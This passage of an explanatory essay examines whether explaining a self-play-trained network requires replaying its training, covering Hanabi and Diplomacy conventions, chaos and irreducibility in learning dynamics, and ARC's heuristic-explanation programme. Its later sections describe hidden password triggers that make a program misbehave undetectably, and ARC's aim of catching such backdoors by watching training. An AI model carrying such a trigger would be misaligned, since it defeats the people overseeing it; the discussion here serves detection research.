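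*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes an Other-Play agent that almost always points out a playable card by its number, a convention that can be stated in one sentence. But relabelling colours doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. One of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This rule treats the colours alike, but the hints could just as well have meant the fourth card.

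Another method, off-belief learning, goes further by training agents, at its first level, to treat a partner's past actions as evidence only of what they literally reveal. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, such agents scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Giving up conventions lowered the self-play score by about 3.5 points but made agents from different runs almost interchangeable.

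In a test of one training method in one game, the programming details that were varied made no measurable difference beyond that of the seed. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained 176 Other-Play policies for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 variants of the code with eight seeds each. They discarded half the variants because the agents played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same variant but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. They also found that the scores of mixed pairs tended to cluster around several values rather than spread evenly. Training may therefore lead to a limited number of outcomes, although some clusters could reflect weak agents.

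The full game of Diplomacy has seven players, who compete but need temporary allies to make much progress. An attack often needs one unit to move and another to support exactly that move, so allies have to agree on which unit does which. Since there are more than two players, strategies taken from different equilibria need not form an equilibrium when combined.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA twice on the full game with different seeds and placed one agent from each run among six from the other. Seven equally successful agents would each score 14.3%, but the single agents scored 7.5% and 3.2%. A DORA agent among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, while a SearchBot among six DORA agents scored 1.1%. An agent whose reinforcement learning started from a network trained on human games scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but 3.2% among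 six DORA agents. The initial weights therefore seem to influence which equilibrium self-play reaches. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* adds that agents trained from scratch in a game with free communication would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

Language models start from human text, which may give them shared conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 in Hanabi when each played only with copies of itself, and mixed teams scored in between. This is preliminary evidence from one pair of models, but the mixed teams' scores did not collapse as the SAD agents' did.

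### What it takes to explain a convention

The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem with several possible solutions and sustains itself. Explaining a convention therefore requires an equilibrium argument, which shows why each player benefits from following it while the others do, and a record of which solution the players adopted. In the lever game, the record identifies one of ten levers, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, however long the agents trained.

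The training history also explains why the agents chose the seventh lever rather than the third. Perhaps the random initial weights slightly favoured the seventh and training amplified the difference. This history isn't needed to predict the agents' behaviour from the finished weights, which already encode the choice. But someone who has only the rules and the seed may have to replay at least the part of training in which the agents settled on a lever.

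Real conventions are harder to list. Even if each of Hanabi's five colour hints meant playing a different one of five cards, there would be 120 possible codes, and specifying one would take about 7 bits. The meaning of a hint can also depend on earlier hints, the cards on the table and the stage of the game.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for conventions in finished Hanabi agents without using their training history. For each card an agent played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the rules and the literal content of the hints, and then compared these predictions with how often the plays actually failed. At the first level of off-belief learning, where agents should use no conventions, plays failed 1.6 percentage points less often than predicted. At the fifth level the gap was 21.7 points,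 and it was largest, about 40 points, for cards played immediately after a colour hint about them. Over five seeds, the fifth-level gap averaged 21.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, so these runs relied on conventions to a similar extent.

A positive gap doesn't prove that a convention exists, since a partner who merely tends to point out playable cards would also produce such a gap. The method also uses observed games, so by itself it doesn't explain the network in the sense of predicting behaviour without samples. But it helps locate possible conventions, and Fukushima and Puphal then intervened by stopping agents from playing cards in particular situations where the gap was large. Blocking the situations one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, while blocking them all together lowered it by 1.84. When one situation was blocked, the agents partly compensated in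 others. A list of separate conventions would therefore predict the agents' behaviour poorly unless it also described how the conventions depend on one another.

Even chess, where the equilibrium value is unique, leaves room for arbitrary choices. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four training runs at one well-known position, the Ruy Lopez opening after White's third move. The percentages are the probabilities the networks gave to Black's replies before any search, after a million training steps:

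| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

In chess theory, neither move is much better than the other. This resembles the stone game at multiples of four, where nothing in training favoured one losing move over another. AlphaZero's loop probably strengthens any preference between such moves, because its search favours moves that the network already rates highly. Predicting the reply takes an account of why both moves are good, plus about one bit of information.

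The runs also had much in common. Three of them began with nearly equal probabilities for White's 20 possible first moves, or 4.32 bits of uncertainty, and ended with 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits. A second run gave similar results when the researchers tested which human chess concepts they could read from the network.

Nobody has counted how many choices of this kind a whole chess network contains. Even if each of AlphaZero's 700,000 updates had settled a separate choice among ten options, recording them all would take only about 290 kilobytes. But someone would still have to work out what the choices were and how each one affected the later ones.

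## When the course of learning has no shortcut

An argument about equilibrium makes a replay unnecessary because it takes less work than the training did. Some computations may have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn their result is to carry out every step. If training loops are among them, nobody can work out where one leads without running it. This possibility is the strongest case for the claim that explaining the network requires replaying its training.

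### Limits on predicting programs

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that no general method can predict all programs much faster than running them. Suppose a fast predictor could take any program's code and any input, and determine whether the program would answer "yes" within a certain number of steps. Someone could then write a second program that reads a program's code, uses the predictor to find out what that program answers when given its own code, and gives the opposite answer. When this second program is given its own code, it answers the opposite of what the predictor forecast for it. It also finishes within the step limit, because the predictor is fast. The forecast is therefore wrong, so the predictor can't exist.

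The theorem rules out a single shortcut that works for every program, but many individual programs have one of their own. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes a billion steps, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 takes three. The theorem also doesn't apply to a single run, such as AlphaZero's training from one particular seed, because a program that already contains the final weights can print them immediately. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) makes this point about fixed inputs in general.

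Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, from the 1980s, is meant to apply to single runs. A process is irreducible if no method reaches its *n*th state faster than going through the states before it. Zwirn and Delahaye defined this formally in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), and proved that if a process meets the definition, no computation of the *n*th state is faster than the simulation. Showing that a given process is irreducible is much harder. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most cellular automata with complex behaviour are irreducible. But Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof for only one elementary automaton, rule 110, which can carry out any computation.

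Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies the idea to trained systems. In one experiment, every cell in a grid follows one of two simple rules, and the goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training changes the rule of one randomly chosen cell at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. This succeeds easily, and different random changes lead to different solutions. Most are complicated and have no recognizable mechanism, although a person can build a simple solution by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right spot.

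Wolfram compares such a system to a wall built from stones that happened to be lying around. The wall stands, but there is no deeper reason for its pattern. He concludes that there will be no "general narrative explanation" of what trained systems do, except in "pockets of computational reducibility" where simpler laws hold.

His evidence is that the solutions look complicated, which doesn't prove that they are irreducible. He is also mainly interested in accounts that people can follow, whereas an explanation in the sense used here may be a huge file for a computer. But if he is right, such a file might have to list many unrelated facts.

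### Learners that chase each other

Self-play may seem more orderly than random changes to a grid, because the opponent always gives the learner something definite to improve. In rock-paper-scissors, this isn't enough to make the learner settle down. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities with which it plays rock, paper and scissors against an identical copy. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so rock earns *s* − *p* on average. Under a standard rule called replicator dynamics, each probability grows at a rate equal to the move's payoff minus the learner's average payoff, which is zero here:

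$$\dot r = r(s-p), \qquad \dot p = p(r-s), \qquad \dot s = s(p-r)$$

The dots stand for rates of change. The three growth rates, *s* − *p*, *r* − *s* and *p* − *r*, add up to zero, so the product *rps* never changes. The product is 1/27 at the equilibrium, where each move has a probability of one third, and smaller everywhere else. A learner that starts anywhere else therefore circles the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

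Programs learn in separate rounds rather than continuously. The corresponding rule, multiplicative weights, multiplies each move's probability by *e* to the power of η times the move's payoff, then rescales the three probabilities to add up to one. With η = 1 and a start at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, the learner plays 61% paper after 4 rounds, 76% scissors after 9 and 87% rock after 14. The circles get wider because each update overshoots slightly.

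More complex games mix such cycles with real progress. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) separates games into a transitive part, in which stronger agents beat weaker ones, and a cyclic part that resembles rock-paper-scissors. Self-play steadily improves an agent on the transitive part but can cycle without progress on the other. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) argues that in games such as Go and StarCraft II, cycles are most common at intermediate skill and become rarer near perfect play. The temporary decline Tian and colleagues saw in their Go program is compatible with this, though a decline alone doesn't prove there was a cycle.

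If a learner moves in a regular cycle, anyone who knows the cycle's length and the starting point can calculate where the learner will be after a million rounds.

### When small differences grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, so a long-range forecast needs a more exact measurement of the start than anyone can make. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors when two players each adjust their own strategy by replicator dynamics. They had made one small change to the rules, so that every tie gives one player a fixed reward and the other an equal loss. Without the reward, all simulated paths were regular.

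With a reward of 0.25, some paths became chaotic. In one case, the first player started with 50% rock, 1% paper and 49% scissors, and small differences grew tenfold about every 47 units of time. The path was still chaotic when that player started with 3% paper but regular with 4%. Sato and colleagues showed the chaos by simulation rather than proof. The game isn't especially artificial. They give the example of two broadcasters competing for the same audience, one of which is better at every type of programme.

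Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved a much broader result for multiplicative weights, covering every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones in which each player has a move that is best whatever the opponent does. They studied the total payoff that each move would have earned so far, since these totals determine the players' probabilities. The volume of a small region of possible totals grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so some totals that began close together must end up far apart.

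The proof applies to ordinary games, but it guarantees that small differences grow only while no probability gets too close to zero, and the players tend to drift towards strategies where some probabilities do. The updates must also be very small. For a game with three moves per player, the step size can be at most 1/2,592, and at that size the proof allows a small difference to take many millions of rounds to double. The proof is also about differences in the payoff totals, and different totals can give the same probabilities.

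Other studies examined how common chaos is. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games with random payoffs and found that learning could settle, cycle or become chaotic. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) report that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players increases. However, random payoffs are a poor model of chess, where similar positions often call for similar moves.

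### A game that can run any program

Chaotic systems can usually be simulated for any length of time, even if the forecast is inexact. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proved a stronger result about what learning can do in the long run. It showed that no-regret learning in games can simulate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. "No-regret" means that, over time, a learner does about as well on average as the best single move would have done.

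The proof has three steps:

1. Earlier work on the mathematics of fluids had constructed a flow on a 17-dimensional sphere that simulates a universal computer. A point that moves with the flow enters a certain region exactly when the computer stops with a certain output.
2. Andrade and colleagues extended the flow to the surrounding space in such a way that other paths approach the sphere, and shifted everything so that all coordinates are positive.
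3. A known method then translates the flow into replicator dynamics for some game. The starting probabilities represent the computer's input, and learning carries out the computation.

No program can determine for every computer program whether that program will ever stop. Therefore, no program can determine for every game and starting point whether replicator dynamics will ever reach a given set of strategies, such as those close to an equilibrium.

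The game is extremely artificial. Andrade and colleagues show only that about 125 quadrillion moves are enough, though they expect far fewer would do. The game also isn't necessarily zero-sum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to chess. The learner plays against an identical copy of itself, as in self-play, but it learns continuously and with unlimited precision. For multiplicative weights, which learns in rounds, they prove only that it can simulate a computer for any fixed number of steps if its updates are small enough. Whether it can do so indefinitely remains open.

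Even this game might have a shortcut. If learning takes many rounds to simulate one step of the computer, someone who recognizes that computer could run it directly and get the answer sooner. The theorem rules out a method that works for every game, but understanding what a particular game computes can still save work.

### Predicting a state and explaining a property

All these results concern the state of a system, such as the exact probabilities after a million rounds. An explanation of a network has to predict its behaviour, and many properties of behaviour don't depend on the exact state. An office room contains about 10²⁵ gas molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the pressure of the gas is easy to calculate from its temperature and density.

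In rock-paper-scissors, the same equations that make the learner circle also determine its average. The logarithm of *r* changes at the rate *s* − *p*. After a full circle it returns to its old value, so *s* and *p* must have been equal on average. The same argument applies to the other two moves, so each has an average probability of exactly one third, whatever the size of the circle. The chaotic version has a similar regularity. Sato and colleagues note that the average payoffs on every path equal those at the equilibrium.

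Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, studied a large population that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. They proved that learning is chaotic if people adapt fast enough and the roads differ, but that the average share on each road still approaches its equilibrium value. In the simplest case, where everyone learns in the same way, this takes only a few lines to show. Let *x* be the share on the first road, *b* its equilibrium value and *a* the speed of learning. The update is

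$$\log\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \log\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} - a(x_t - b)$$

Write *L* for the logarithm. Adding up *T* rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} x_t - b = \frac{L_0 - L_T}{aT}$$

*L* falls whenever the road is too full and rises whenever it is too empty, so it stays within limits. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. This calculation doesn't require knowing where the drivers are in any particular round. With *b* = 0.6, *a* = 20 and half the drivers on the first road at the start, the share goes from 50% to 88%, then to 3%, then to almost 100%. The average of these four values is already 60.2%.

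Bielawski and colleagues also show that drivers lose more time on average than they would at equilibrium, because crowded rounds add more delay than quiet rounds save. The average share isn't enough to calculate how much more time they lose, because that depends on how large the swings are.

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata. They divided the cells into groups of neighbours, replaced each group with a single symbol, and checked whether some automaton could correctly predict later symbols using only the current ones. Rule 146 produces seemingly random patterns. But if a group of three cells counts as "on" only when all three are on, the groups follow rule 128, under which a group stays on only if both its neighbours are also on. A solid row of ten "on" groups, or 30 cells, therefore loses one group at each end every three steps and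 disappears after 15 steps, regardless of what the surrounding cells do.

The method found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 automata, but often the description was no simpler or more useful. For rule 110, the only simple description it found was that one particular pattern of five cells never appears after the start. Rule 30, on which the language models of Finzi and colleagues made no progress, was among the 16 automata for which the method found no coarser description. Whether an irreducible system is predictable thus depends on the question. People want to know whether a network is strong or safe, for example, and those questions may not be among the ones with easy answers.

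A long computation can also have a result that is easy to explain. A computer might need years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but one multiplication shows that the factors are right. Limits on predicting a result don't limit how quickly someone can explain it once they have it. As with logical depth, starting from the finished weights is very different from starting from the rules of chess.

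### What remains of the argument

Suppose a chaotic detail of training decides whether a chess network misplays a certain endgame. Nobody could predict this from the rules and the seed without something close to a replay. But someone with the finished network might still discover the weakness by analysing how the weights evaluate that endgame. The argument from irreducibility shows that explaining a network requires replay only if the behaviour that matters depends on unpredictable details of training and the effect of these details is too hard to work out from the weights.

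The first condition is plausible for some networks. MuZero's scores in Q\*bert varied enormously between training runs, and DORA agents from separate runs did badly in games with each other. These differences matter to users, and general facts about the game don't predict them. But they don't show that the final network is hard to analyse, as the simpler Hanabi conventions illustrate.

The main support for the second condition is ARC's worst-case comparison with scrambled programs. Even in that case, records from the original run might make a second run unnecessary.

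None of the results in this section shows that a trained network meets both conditions. Sato et al., Cheung and Piliouras, and Andrade et al. studied players that keep a separate probability for each move, and Wolfram offered no proof for his small grids. A proof for a real network would have to rule out every explanation that takes less work than a replay, including ones nobody has thought of.

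## Building the explanation while the network is trained

Someone who follows a training run from the start can record each piece of structure as it forms, so nobody has to rerun the training or decipher the finished weights without that record. ARC has built its research programme around this idea. Whether it can work depends on what an explanation has to achieve, which ARC has tried to define precisely.

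### Why there should be an explanation at all

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If threes made up 11% of the digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would look for a cause. The reason doesn't have to be a proof. Most mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of pi's expansion because nothing about pi seems to favour any digit, but nobody has proved it.

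ARC turned this no-coincidence principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that the input can always be recovered from the output. In a random reversible circuit with 30-bit inputs and outputs, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly one chance in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, 1,024 inputs should do so. The chance that none do is about *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with no such inputs almost certainly has some special structure. One example is a circuit that flips every bit, which turns the ten final zeros into ones.

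The conjecture, which Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) restate in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, is that there is a single fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this rare property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models too.

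Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would imply that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which ARC and most specialists consider false. Many theoretical computer scientists doubt even the 99% version. ARC examined small circuits with the property and found their structure obvious, but large circuits might be different.

Dunbar and Aaronson propose moving the question to neural networks. They show that a very wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs if its activation function, the curve each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but the equally common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, must first be shifted down by about 0.4. The rare property they suggest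 is that no input in a given set produces an output with only negative numbers. This is a first step, since the networks are untrained and their analysis leaves out some effects of limited width.

A principle that reasons exist isn't enough to judge how good a given explanation is. Requiring formal proof wouldn't work well, because a proof about a network has to allow for every way its parts might interact, even by accident, which makes the guarantees too loose to be useful. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead measures explanations in bits, adding the surprise contained in the explanation to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known.

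ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, there is one bit of surprise for each of the 256 possible inputs, or 256 bits in total. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Pointing this out takes one bit and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The circuit also has two halves that mirror each other, with an OR in one half wherever the other has an AND, and a matching pattern of NOT gates. The two halves therefore always output opposite values, so the last gate always receives one TRUE. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

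ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its negation, so there was no reason to expect anything shorter than 23 bits. More generally, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the phenomenon. If the two match, there is probably nothing left to explain. For a trained network, that selection happened during training.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

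The practical test of an explanation is whether it helps predict what the network does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a case in which it helps greatly. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

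ARC's matching sampling principle sets a more modest minimum for all networks. Let *M* be the network's result in a situation *c* with random numbers *x*. In chess, *c* could be a position, *x* the random numbers that decide the moves, and *M* could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Let μ(*c*) be the true average of *M* in that situation. An estimator *G* receives the weights *w* and advice *h*, and has a computing budget of about *m* runs of the network. In slightly simplified notation, the principle claims that for some advice no longer than roughly the network itself,

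$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G_m(w,h,c) - \mu(c))^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\operatorname{Var}_x M(c,x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of someone who plays *m* games from each position and counts the wins. If the network wins half its games, 10,000 games give the winning rate to within about half a percentage point. The estimator should do at least as well in the same time, on average over random positions. We average over positions because advice about a single position could contain the answer.

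The estimator also has to be mechanistic, which means it may not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would now estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator without further advice has to estimate 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it can correct the rough analysis only for those 100 inputs. If the network does output 1 on every input, there should be advice that explains why.

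Advice can identify related parts of a computation. For the circuit (*x*₁ AND *x*₂) AND (*x*₂ AND *x*₃), an estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gives a probability of ¼ × ¼, or 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets contain *x*₂. Advice can also identify inputs that don't affect the output. If only the first ten of a circuit's 100 input bits affect its output, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact average. A sampler would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish an average of 0.49 from 0.50.

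The advice only has to cover the structure, so in the second example it doesn't list the 1,024 outputs. ARC expects networks to contain a vast amount of such unstructured detail, which the estimator computes as its budget *m* increases. ARC requires the advice to be at most roughly as long as the network, and argues that it would be another outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than could fit into the object itself.

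### Learning the explanation step by step

Knowing that suitable advice exists doesn't help unless someone can find it. ARC argues informally that finding it should take a manageable amount of computation. The argument is easiest to follow for very crude kinds of training.

If training consisted of trying random weights until some worked, and the explanation were no longer than the weights, then finding an explanation by trying random ones would take no longer than the training did. Training could instead start from some weights, try small random changes and keep those that reduce the loss. Someone with a good explanation of the network at one step would then need to update it for the next. If a 30-bit change to the weights requires at most a 30-bit change to the explanation, there are about a billion candidates for each, so updating the explanation takes about as much computation as finding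 the change to the weights. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but ARC thinks an argument that works for random changes can probably be extended to it.

The weak point is the assumption that explanations are no larger than what they explain. The Game of Life is the counterexample already mentioned, and ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through it with illustrative numbers. Two sensors lie on a diagonal, 25 cells apart, and each detects a live cell 0.1% of the time. If they were independent, the second would respond exactly 100 steps after the first about 0.0001% of the time, but this happens 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often. The cause is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders aren't part of the game's rules, so an explanation that includes them can be longer than the rules.

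ARC's fix is to let the explainer search as well. In the example, 10% of the cells start out alive, and a suitable glider appears by chance at about 0.004% of positions, or one in 25,000, so simulating a few tens of thousands of random patches should turn one up. If gliders were too rare to find this way, they would also be too rare to produce the correlation. Including gliders raises the predicted rate from 0.0001% to about 0.004%, which is still less than half the true figure, partly because this simple calculation ignores gliders that form later. The search here takes no more computation than the simulation that needs explaining, though it remains a conjecture that this holds generally.

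The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle makes the claim precise. A training algorithm turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm turns the same seed into advice, using at most a constant multiple of the training's computation. If the two algorithms use the same amount of computation, the developer needs twice as much in total, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

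Formally, the explaining algorithm receives only the seed, so it would have to repeat the training, which its compute budget allows. In practice, it would observe the original run. Replaying the training and observing it therefore differ in compute only by a constant factor, and the statement doesn't prove that either is necessary.

### Why the finished weights may not be enough

ARC expects watching the training to be necessary because of a comparison with scrambled programs, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of equal length give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled program came from.

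A simpler example shows that watching a program being built can reveal something that inspecting the finished program can't. Suppose a program stores a 300-bit number. It uses a formula to turn any 100-bit password into a 300-bit number, and it misbehaves if the result equals the stored number. One developer picks a password and stores the corresponding number, so the program has a working trigger. Another stores 300 random bits. Only one 300-bit number in 2²⁰⁰ has a matching password, so the second program is almost certainly harmless. If the formula is cryptographically secure, nobody can efficiently tell the two programs apart by inspecting them. But anyone who watched the developers choose the numbers knows which program was given a trigger.

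ARC therefore wants the explainer to add to the advice whenever the network learns something. ARC's examples include a rule of thumb in Go about which moves to consider when the board looks a certain way. ARC thinks extracting all such knowledge from a finished network is probably infeasible in the worst case, but extracting it during training seems likely to be possible. It expects the same approach to catch backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the one in the earlier example, if they arise during the training that the explainer watches. Watching the training is a precaution against the worst case, and some networks may be explainable without it.

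### What this means for self-play

ARC hasn't published a version of the stepwise argument for networks that make their own data, but the argument's formal statement doesn't require the data to come from outside. The extension to self-play below is an inference.

Let *h*ₜ be the advice that explains the weights *w*ₜ. The network plays a batch of games *d*ₜ, and the update produces *w*ₜ₊₁. The explainer then has to calculate

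$$h_{t+1} = E(h_t,\, w_t,\, d_t,\, w_{t+1})$$

A regularity in a fixed dataset comes from outside the training process, and the explainer may have to accept it as given. In self-play, the games come from the rules, some random numbers and the network *w*ₜ, which *h*ₜ already explains. Suppose the network opens nine games out of ten with the king's pawn, and the update on those games improves its defence against that opening. The new advice has to describe the better defence, but it can take the preference for the king's pawn from the old advice, without using anything from the rounds in which that preference arose.

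The stone game works the same way. In round 2, the learner changed its move at six stones because its copy had learned to play correctly from five. Anyone who knew the table after round 1 could explain this change without knowing how round 1 had gone. The explainer could also discard the old reason for taking one stone from six, because the new table no longer depended on it. Advice about a network can likewise stay about the same length as the network, however many rounds the training takes.

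This is an argument by induction, and for AlphaZero it has a good starting point because the first network has random weights, and some of ARC's estimators work without advice on such networks. A reasoning model starts from a pretrained network, so someone must already have explained that network by watching its pretraining as well.

If every step of the induction holds, the regress from version to version is harmless. Explaining a longer run takes more work, but only in proportion to the work of training. AlphaZero's training used about 370 times as much computation for playing games as for updating the network. An explainer that needed about as much computation as the updates would therefore add less than 1% to the total computation, while one that had to search as extensively as AlphaZero did during its games would double it.

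Some training loops require the explainer to keep more than one set of advice. AlphaStar's agents played against frozen copies from much earlier in training, and predicting how such a copy would respond to a new opponent requires advice about that copy too. Storing that advice would take about as much space as storing the copies. AlphaZero learned from recent games played by slightly older versions of itself, but the explainer can store those games instead of keeping advice about the older versions.

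### Where the chain can break

Small omissions could add up. If each update of the advice lost one millionth of the structure it should describe, about half of the structure would be missing after AlphaZero's 700,000 updates (0.999999^700,000 ≈ 0.50). The loop produces plenty of games, so the explainer could compare them with its predictions and look for missing structure where they disagree. But this check can't reveal omissions that matter only in situations that no game has reached, and ARC worries most about those.

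The work per step might also grow. ARC's argument requires each change to the explanation to be about as small as the corresponding change to the network. If each new piece of structure instead forced the explainer to re-examine everything learned before it, the work in each round would be proportional to the number of earlier rounds. Over 700,000 rounds, the total work would be 350,000 times what it would be if the work per round stayed constant.

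Search causes a different difficulty because a long computation may change the weights only slightly. AlphaZero runs 800 simulations to find a good move, and the network then learns to favour that move without searching. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it finds a solution and later reach it much sooner. An explainer that recorded only the weight updates would have to rediscover why the move or solution works. It should also record whole rollouts so that it can use what the search found.

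Training can also select for luck. If it tries a thousand random networks and keeps the best, that network will typically score about three standard deviations above the average, possibly for no reason that anyone could find in its weights. Someone who watched the selection can record that it happened in about ten bits, but can't prove it to anyone who has only the network. ARC accepts this record as advice without proof because the explainer observed the selection. An estimator that relies on such advice is therefore only as trustworthy as the explainer.

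A search may find something that works long before anyone understands why. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher whose "Barack" and "Obama" example came up at the beginning, points to the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to ARC's basic principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. People have found such tables for many sizes, and mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues at ARC could find no simple argument for it. ARC is committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

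Finally, nobody may have followed the training as it happened. Matolcsi imagines ARC completing its method and taking it to an AI company that no longer trains models from scratch but keeps improving a base model from 2024. He believed ARC would then have to ask for a new model. This is a serious obstacle for reasoning models, which usually start from such a base model. For a game agent, an explainer could follow the training afterwards from saved checkpoints and games, and would need to replay it only if these were missing.

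### Which facts may stay unexplained

Matolcsi's main objection, set out in a 2025 series of posts that ARC publicised, concerns facts that a network simply absorbed from its data. An explanation has to stop somewhere, as it does with "Barack" and "Obama", but it isn't obvious where. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. An explainer rewarded for deeper explanations might use its computation to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, and run out before reaching the structure that matters for safety. Matolcsi called this the problem of capacity allocation and saw no plan for solving it.

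Matolcsi raised a related problem about tools. If a model solves problems by running Python code, a full explanation of its success must include why the Python interpreter works, and if it searches the web, the explanation depends on what is on the web. ARC answered at the time that the explanation should contain as much information about these things as the model does. Matolcsi couldn't see how this fitted with the aim of explaining what really happens rather than what the model predicts will happen.

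Christiano evidently wrote ARC's 2026 reply, since the writer mentions having just returned to the organisation. According to the reply, ARC no longer needs capacity allocation. The advice should describe all the structure that the network has learned, regardless of what is asked later, and the estimator handles the unstructured rest with its own computing time. A question so specific that it takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice. For tools and other parts of the outside world, ARC would learn simple facts from data, such as that a calculator gives correct results, and derive the network's performance from them. "The model always behaves nicely" wouldn't count as a simple fact, because it is about as complicated as the model.

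The same reply also rules out brute facts in a purely computational system, so even the disadvantage of losing a queen has to follow from the chess network's mechanism. This stricter requirement applies to all of self-play, because everything in the run follows from the rules of the game, the code and the random numbers.

The stricter rule doesn't require the explainer to find deep theories. A network might have memorized the right moves for piles of five, six and seven stones without learning anything like the rule about multiples of four. An estimator can play out the few possible continuations to confirm that these moves win, without using the general rule. Chess has far too many continuations for that, and it's unknown how much theory an estimator would need instead.

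Reasoning models mix both kinds of fact. Many of the associations they learn from human text can't be derived from anything else. A program that checks answers is purely computational, and so is the effect of its results on the weights. ARC is willing to learn about the outside world from samples because nothing has optimized nature to mislead us, whereas training has optimized the model's weights to look good. ARC doesn't draw this conclusion, but the distinction implies that an explainer shouldn't accept patterns in the model's own attempts at a problem as brute facts, since those attempts come from the same optimized weights. The same caution applies to pretraining text that earlier models wrote.

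Matolcsi has said that he is no longer close enough to the subject to respond in detail. The reply makes clear what ARC is aiming for, which was unclear in 2025, but it doesn't show that the aim is achievable. It also concedes that explaining all of a model's structure makes the programme considerably more ambitious.

### What ARC has achieved so far

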